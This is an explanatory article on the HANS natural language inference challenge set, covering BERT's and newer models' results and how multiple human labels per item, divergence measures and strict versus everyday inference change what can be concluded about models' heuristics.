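After training on items from HANS's own templates, BERT may have scored perfectly only because it had memorized one label per template. McCoy and colleagues checked for this in five experiments, each time leaving six of the 30 templates out of the extra training data and then testing the model on those six.

On the withheld heuristic-breaking templates, BERT averaged 56%, up from 12% before the extra training. On the withheld entailment templates, its average fell from 98% to 73%. These averages correspond to a sensitivity of about 0.75 and a bias of −0.22. BERT's overall sensitivity therefore didn't improve, and nearly all of the gain came from answering "non-entailment" more often. (This is a rough comparison, since some templates score near 0% and others near 100%.)

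The results for individual templates are more revealing. Each row shows accuracy before the extra training and after extra training that withheld the template in question:

| Templates | Entailment, before → after | Non-entailment, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs ("certainly" or "probably") | 100% → 96% | 8% → 84% |
| Clause under "because" or "unless" | 100% → 3% | 50% → 100% |
| Clause under "remembered" or "said" | 99% → 43% | 22% → 98% |
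| Main clause next to "although" or "unless" | 100% → 97% | 0% → 17% |
| Passives | 100% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

BERT succeeded on the adverbs, learning to treat "certainly" and "probably" differently even though it had seen neither adverb template in training. This doesn't show that "non-entailment" is the right label for "probably", because BERT may have carried over the strict standard for entailment that the other HANS templates follow.

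The 100% on "unless" overstates what BERT learned. After the extra training, BERT also rejected nearly all the clauses under "because", so it had lost a distinction it partly made before. Anyone who looked only at the heuristic-breaking items would mistake the result for perfect understanding.

BERT's results on passives show most clearly that a model can learn which label goes with a sentence structure without learning the inference. When the extra training included only entailed passives, BERT labeled the non-entailed ones "entailment", and when it included only non-entailed passives, BERT labeled the entailed ones "non-entailment".

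A test on another dataset gives better evidence that the extra training taught BERT something general. McCoy and colleagues tested it on pairs of comparative sentences written by other researchers. For example, "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" doesn't entail "the dog is not more nasty than the cat". Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. BERT still got all the entailed pairs right, so the improvement didn't come just from a general bias towards answering "non-entailment".

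### Newer models

For recent models, the most informative results come from *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, which reports both halves of HANS. The two models had trained on only 1,000 MNLI items:

| Model | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Sensitivity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 0.608 | 2.8 | −1.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.992 | 0.549 | 2.3 | −1.3 |

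Both models are far more sensitive than BERT, and more sensitive than the crowd workers. But Llama's bias towards "entailment" is as strong as BERT's, and Qwen's isn't much weaker. Without that bias, Llama would score about 92% on HANS instead of 70%. Faulty labels can't easily explain this bias, because both models tell the two kinds of item apart so well. They evidently respond to the distinction that the labels draw, but set their cutoff in the wrong place.

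A written warning did little to move the cutoff. In one condition, every training item came with an instruction not to answer "entailment" just because the hypothesis repeats words from the premise. Accuracy on the heuristic-breaking items rose from 39.2% to 42.3% for Llama and fell from 45.1% to 43.4% for Qwen. A training method that also penalized the model for giving the right answer under misleading instructions did somewhat better, with 47.5% for Llama and 50.3% for Qwen.

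Min and colleagues prompted GPT-4o with the HANS items and got 82%. They don't split this score by label, so GPT-4o's accuracy on the heuristic-breaking half could be anywhere from 64% to 100%. When they added a diagram of each sentence's meaning to the prompt, the score rose to 87%, but accuracy on MNLI fell from 91% to 75%. They found that GPT-4o had become more inclined to answer "no" on both datasets. This happened to help on HANS, so a higher score can come from a change in bias.

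Nobody seems to have published a HANS score for any of the leading models of 2026. A related paper, *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026), tested language models on MNLI and ANLI items with words removed, and on 368 new items that no model could have seen. It attributes the models' success on the damaged MNLI items to shortcuts in the dataset rather than memorization, but leaves open whether lexical overlap is one of them. HANS has been public since 2019, so a test of current models would also need newly generated items.

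It would also need better labels, because disputed items matter much more for a strong model than they did for BERT. In Yuan and colleagues' test, GPT-4 failed 20% of the items that break the constituent heuristic. If the HANS code draws its key words evenly, about 18% of those items use "probably", "said", or "unless" next to the main clause. These disputed items could therefore account for nearly all of GPT-4's failures on this heuristic or for none of them, and we can't tell which from the overall score.

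## How several labels per item change the claim about a heuristic

An overall failure rate combines clear items with disputed ones, which makes GPT-4's 20% failure rate on the constituent items hard to interpret. With enough labels per item, we can score the two groups separately, and this can change the conclusion completely.

Here is a made-up example. A challenge set has 100 heuristic-breaking items. On 60 of them, everyone gives the gold label. On the other 40, 60% of people give the gold label and 40% give the heuristic's answer. The table shows how often people and two models give the heuristic's answer:

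| | 60 unanimous items | 40 disputed items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0% | 40% | 16% |
| Model A | 17% (10 items) | 100% (40 items) | 50% |
| Model B | 83% (50 items) | 0% | 50% |

Both models fail half of the items, and both give the heuristic's answer 34 points more often than people do. But most of Model A's failures are answers that many people would also give, while all of Model B's are answers that nobody would give. Subtracting the overall human rate can't show this difference, so results need to be split by how much people agree on each item.

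The claim about the heuristic holds for Model B, because neither wrong labels nor a second reading can explain 50 failures on items that everyone reads the same way. But the claim needs an exception, because a model that only counted shared words would also fail the 40 disputed items, and Model B does not. Perhaps those items all contain "probably", and the model has learned to answer "neutral" whenever that word appears.

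For Model A, the claim becomes much weaker. The model gives the heuristic's answer on only 10 of the 60 unanimous items. With so few items, the true rate could be from about 9% to 28%, but even 28% is far below what we'd expect from a model that follows the heuristic whenever it applies. The heuristic may still explain those 10 failures.

Model A's answers to the disputed items may support a different claim, that the model shares a reading with a large minority of people. The table can't confirm this because its averages don't show whether the same people give the heuristic's answer each time. If the same 40% always do, perhaps because they think "probably" is enough for entailment, then two people in five answer these items exactly as Model A does. But the averages would be the same if every reader gave the heuristic's answer on a random 16 of the 40 items. Then nobody would answer like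 Model A, and its 100% would look like an exaggerated human tendency or the heuristic itself. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to record who gave each label and compare the model with individual annotators.

A model can also resemble Model A on one test and Model B on another. On ChaosNLI, BERT and its contemporaries were right on about 90% of the items with the most agreement, so they failed mostly where people disagreed. That result is weak evidence about HANS, where BERT fails many undisputed items.

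### Deciding which items count as agreed

With 100 annotators per item, requiring every label to match would exclude nearly every item. ChaosNLI's annotators still missed about 8% of the easy check items after training, and at that rate all 100 would agree on a perfectly clear item about 0.02% of the time. Requiring only 85 matching labels would keep about 99% of such clear items and admit only about 1% of the items on which readers split 75 to 25.

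Five annotators per item separate disputed items from undisputed ones less accurately. If 60% of readers favor the gold label on a disputed item, all five annotators will choose it about 8% of the time, so about three of the 40 disputed items in the example would end up in the unanimous group. Model A's failure rate in that group would rise from 17% to 21%. If 75% of readers favored the gold label, it would rise to 28%. Too few labels can therefore make a model that shares a human reading look more like it is following the heuristic.

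Researchers should fix the threshold before they look at the model's answers, since one chosen afterward could favor either conclusion. Items whose gold label nearly everyone rejects shouldn't go into the agreed group, even though people agree on them, because their labels may be wrong and need checking first.

### Scoring a model against all the labels

Dividing items into two groups treats an item whose labels split 55 to 45 the same as one whose labels split 80 to 20. Scoring rules that use the full label distribution avoid this.

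The usual rule, majority accuracy, gives full credit for the most common label and none for any other. Both models in the example score 50% under it. A simple alternative gives credit in proportion to the votes, so an answer chosen by 40% of people earns 0.4 points. Model A then scores 66, with 50 points from the unanimous items and 16 from the disputed ones (40 × 0.4). Model B scores 34, with 10 points from the unanimous items and 24 from the disputed ones. These totals should be compared with 84, the most any model could score on this set. A randomly chosen person would score about 81.

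Proportional credit separates the two models well, but it can't show whether a model recognizes that readers are divided. The most popular label always earns the most, so the best strategy is to give that label every time. To measure whether a model captures the split, researchers compare the model's probabilities with people's votes. The most common measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD). If $p_i$ is the share of people who chose label $i$ and $q_i$ is the model's probability for it, then

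$$\text{JSD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \frac{p_i+q_i}{2}$$

The divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical. Suppose 60% of people say "non-entailment" and 40% say "entailment", while the model puts all its probability on "entailment". The midpoints $m_i$ are 0.3 and 0.7, and the divergence is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.3} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.7}\right) + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1}{0.7} \approx 0.27$$

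Some papers report the square root of this number, the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.52 here. Both are often abbreviated JSD, so it's worth checking which one a paper uses and the base of its logarithm. The largest possible distance is 0.83 with natural logarithms and 1 with base 2.

The table gives the distance for other models, using natural logarithms:

| Model's probability of "entailment" | Disputed item (40% of people say "entailment") | Unanimous item (nobody does) |
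|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| 50% | 0.07 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0.40 | 0 |

A model that always answers 50% scores nearly perfectly on the disputed item, although it may not use the item's text at all. An average over many disputed items can therefore give a good score to a model whose answers are only vague.

For claims about a heuristic, a worse problem is that the distance ignores direction. Suppose again that 40% of people say "entailment". A model that gives "entailment" a probability of 60% leans towards the heuristic, and its distance from people is 0.14. A model that gives it 20% leans away from the heuristic but gets a slightly worse score, 0.16.

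A more informative measure is the model's probability of "entailment" minus the share of people who say "entailment", calculated separately for unanimous and disputed items. If we treat each answer in the example as a probability of 0 or 100%, Model A's probability exceeds the human share by 17 points on unanimous items and by 60 on disputed ones. Model B's probability exceeds the human share by 83 points on unanimous items and falls 40 points below it on disputed ones.

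### How far models are from people

Nie, Zhou and Bansal used the Jensen-Shannon distance to compare nine models from 2018 to 2020 with ChaosNLI's 100 labels per item. As a human baseline, they used the second group of 100 people who had relabeled some of the items.

| Compared with the first 100 people | SNLI items | MNLI items |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for every label | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Closest model | 0.22 | 0.31 |
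| A second group of 100 people | 0.06 | 0.07 |

On the MNLI items, no model came closer to people's labels than a guess that gave each label the same probability. Accuracy was also a poor guide to closeness. The smaller version of BERT came closest but had the second-lowest accuracy.

The human figures in these results compare two groups of people, so they don't show that the models are much less human than any one person. They are also about as low as they could be, since two random groups of 100 from the same crowd would be about 0.06 apart by chance on an item where all three labels get votes. (This assumes natural logarithms, which fit the published figures, although the paper gives 1 as the maximum distance.) An individual who picks one label is much further from the crowd. On an item that splits readers 75 to 25, the average person is 0.39 away, about the same as a guess that gives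 the three labels equal probability.

Newer models come closer to the distribution of people's labels. Madaan and colleagues found that all the Llama 3.1 and Mistral models they tested were closer to it on the MNLI items than equal probabilities for every label would be. Larger models were closer than smaller ones, although Nie, Zhou and Bansal had seen no such benefit from size. The gap also shrank steadily during the training of two Llama-style models. Even so, the newer models remained much further from people's labels than a second group of people would be. Madaan and colleagues tested only base models, which have not had the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, so their results may not apply to the systems most people use.

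None of those models had trained on people's disagreements. In the 2025 Learning With Disagreements shared task, an open competition, teams did train systems for this purpose. Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report the results. The NLI part used the labels from VariErr's first round. Its distance measure is different from the Jensen-Shannon distance, but 0 is again a perfect score:

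| System | Distance from the annotators' labels |
|---|---|
| twinhter, a BERT-based system | 0.233 |
| Uncertain Mis(Takes), based on generated explanations | 0.308 |
| Always the most frequent distribution in the training data | 0.595 |
| Random guess | 0.676 |

The organizers ranked the top two systems as tied because the difference between them wasn't statistically significant. Both did far better than the simple baselines, so disagreement is at least partly predictable.

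Some of that success may not carry over to a challenge set. The twinhter team trained its system on each annotator's labels separately, and the same four annotators had labeled the test items, so the system could learn their personal habits. It also used the annotators' written explanations, which often reveal the label. If it saw explanations for the test items too, its task was much easier than predicting disagreement from the two sentences alone.

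Uncertain Mis(Takes) is more relevant to someone who has a challenge set but no annotator votes. For each item, a language model wrote 128 explanations, and another model grouped the ones that entailed each other. The team used the spread of explanations across these groups to help predict how people's labels would divide. This could help choose which items need more human labels, but it can't replace those labels.

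### What a model's probabilities mean

These comparisons treat a model's probabilities as a forecast of how people would vote. But a 40% probability for "entailment" may instead reflect uncertainty about a single right answer. Someone taking a test in a language they barely know will likewise be unsure about many items that every fluent reader answers the same way.

Ordinary training encourages a model to predict the gold label, which is usually a majority vote. If 75% of readers favor a label, it will win the majority in a group of five about 90% of the time. A model that predicted such majorities as well as possible would therefore give this label a probability of 90%. The distance between the model's distribution and people's would be 0.14, about twice the distance between the two groups in ChaosNLI, even though the model had done exactly what it was trained to do.

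Annotators can also disagree without being unsure. Riedler, Orth and colleagues had five annotators label each of 225 SNLI items and rate their own confidence from 1 to 6 (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026). Average confidence was 5.4 on unanimous items and still 4.7 on items that split the annotators three to two, so people on both sides were fairly sure of their answers.

Riedler and colleagues then tested 13 open models that can read both text and images. On the text items, the models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with people's disagreement and lack of confidence (median rank correlation 0.235). A model's uncertainty is therefore poor evidence of whether an item is ambiguous.

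The numbers also depend on how researchers convert a model's raw scores for the possible answers into probabilities. The usual method, softmax, depends on the differences between scores, so scores of 20, 18 and 16 become about 87%, 12% and 2%. In *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026) instead divided each score by the total, which turns the same scores into 37%, 33% and 30% and makes the model look almost undecided rather than confident. They report that their main findings hold under both methods, but the size of their divergences is not comparable with results based on softmax.

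Chen and colleagues studied seven open models that write out their reasoning before answering. On ChaosNLI's MNLI items, reasoning brought six of the seven closer to people's votes, although the accuracy of five of them fell. The researchers then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On these items, the choice of reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only about 9% of the variation in divergence from people's votes. Most of the remaining variation in divergence depended on which model gave the final answer.

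The 99% is less surprising because the reasoning often ends with an answer. When the researchers cut the last tenth of the text, the remaining text explained only 65% of the variation in accuracy. This is still a problem for anyone who reads a model's probabilities after it has finished reasoning. By then the model has often written its conclusion, so a high probability may mainly reflect that sentence.

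A simpler way to test whether a model can predict disagreement is to ask it what share of readers would choose each label. This forecast should be scored separately from the model's own answers, since a model can follow a heuristic in those answers and still correctly predict that most people wouldn't.

### Strict and everyday inference

Some of the disagreement disappears if we count only the labels that a test distinguishes. McCoy and colleagues merged neutral and contradiction for items like "The actor was helped by the judge", which suggests but does not entail that the actor did not help the judge.

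We should therefore merge the labels before measuring agreement. In a ChaosNLI item that Choi reproduces, the premise describes boats "guided by their experienced pilots", and the hypothesis is that these boats lack experienced pilots. The votes were 7 for entailment, 45 for neutral and 48 for contradiction. With three labels, this is one of the more divided items, but 93 of the 100 people agree once neutral and contradiction are merged.

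Merging neutral and contradiction into non-entailment also leaves two ways to score a model that outputs three probabilities. Suppose it gives 40% to entailment, 35% to neutral and 25% to contradiction. Its top answer is entailment, but its total for non-entailment is 60%. McCoy and colleagues used the top answer and found that adding the probabilities made little difference, because their models almost always put more than half of the probability on one label. Merging the labels in the training data also gave similar results. For a model with flatter probabilities, the choice could matter a lot, so researchers should score it both ways.

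Merging doesn't help when strict and everyday readers disagree about whether the premise entails the hypothesis. In HANS, the clearest case is a clause under a verb such as "said". A verb is called veridical if the clause under it must be true, as with "knew". In *How Well Do NLI Models Capture Verb Veridicality?*, Ross and Pavlick (2019) collected human judgments for 1,500 sentence pairs covering 137 verbs. People's judgments mostly matched linguistic theory, but people tended to treat verbs as veridical more often than the theory predicts, and BERT showed the same tendency more strongly.

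Several labels per item show how often people accept the clause, which is a better baseline than the zero that HANS assumes. BERT answered "entailment" on 78% of the HANS items with a clause under "said", "hoped" and similar verbs. Suppose (these numbers are made up) that people accept the clause half of the time under "said" and 5% of the time under "hoped". If BERT accepts it about 78% of the time under both verbs, the constituent heuristic is a good explanation. If BERT accepts nearly every clause under "said" and few under "hoped", its behavior looks more like an exaggerated version of the human reading. Ross and Pavlick found that BERT's answers did depend on the verb, on negation and on the form of the clause. So BERT doesn't accept every clause, although it may still accept too many.

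Another design gives each item a separate label for each kind of inference. Jeretic, Warstadt and colleagues (2020) did this in *Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?*, which introduced IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 generated pairs. Part of the set tests implicatures, or things that a sentence suggests without strictly saying them, such as the "not all" that usually goes with "some". Labels for such pairs look like this:

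| Premise → hypothesis | Logical label | Pragmatic label |
|---|---|---|
| Some guests left → All guests left | Neutral | Contradiction |
| Some guests left → Not all guests left | Neutral | Entailment |
| All guests left → Some guests left | Entailment | Contradiction |

Merging neutral and contradiction resolves the first row but not the other two. With both labels, a researcher can check whether a model follows one standard consistently. Jeretic and colleagues found that BERT, after training on MNLI, reliably treated "not all" as following from "some". A test with only logical labels would count this as an error, though it's a normal everyday inference. A model that answered "entailment" in all three rows would match neither standard, so some other rule would be a more plausible explanation.

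The same approach would suit the "probably" and "said" items in HANS. It requires annotators' votes as well as linguists' judgments, because a pragmatic label shows that an everyday reading exists but not how many people read the sentence that way.

### Can most people be wrong?

Nie, Zhou and Bansal argue for judging models against the whole distribution of human opinions, especially in tasks such as NLI. A school exam, they point out, can reasonably have one official answer because it tests knowledge of an established norm. NLI is supposed to capture the inferences that people actually make, so if half of careful readers infer something, a label that makes them all wrong is a poor description of human inference.

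The opposing view is that most untrained readers can be wrong about whether one sentence entails another, so a vote shouldn't overrule a well-justified label. Choi describes an everyday strategy that could produce such mistakes, in which readers check whether the hypothesis describes the same situation in more general words. This strategy fails with words like "no". For example, "The shop sells no apples" doesn't entail "The shop sells no fruit", because the shop may sell pears. The inference would still be invalid if 70% of hurried readers accepted it, and most of them would probably see the mistake once someone mentioned pears.

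Scoring by votes can reward the error a challenge set was built to catch. If 70% of annotators make that error, proportional credit gives 0.7 to a model that also makes it and 0.3 to a model that avoids it. HANS carries some of the same risk. Three linguists matched 97% of its labels and crowd workers matched only 76%, so many of the crowd's dissenting answers were probably mistakes.

An expert's label isn't automatically justified either. For the "probably" items, that label depends on a stricter standard than MNLI's annotators used. The votes are good evidence about the standard the model learned, but much weaker evidence about the apples example, where both standards give the same answer and the readers missed something.

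Much of this dispute goes away if we judge whether the model's answer is defensible by the reasons for it, and use votes to see how unusual its failure is by counting how many people give the same answer. Explanations that annotators have checked are the best evidence of those reasons. If most people misread the HANS premises that leave out a comma, for instance, BERT's wrong answers on them would still be failures, but they wouldn't be good evidence of a shortcut.
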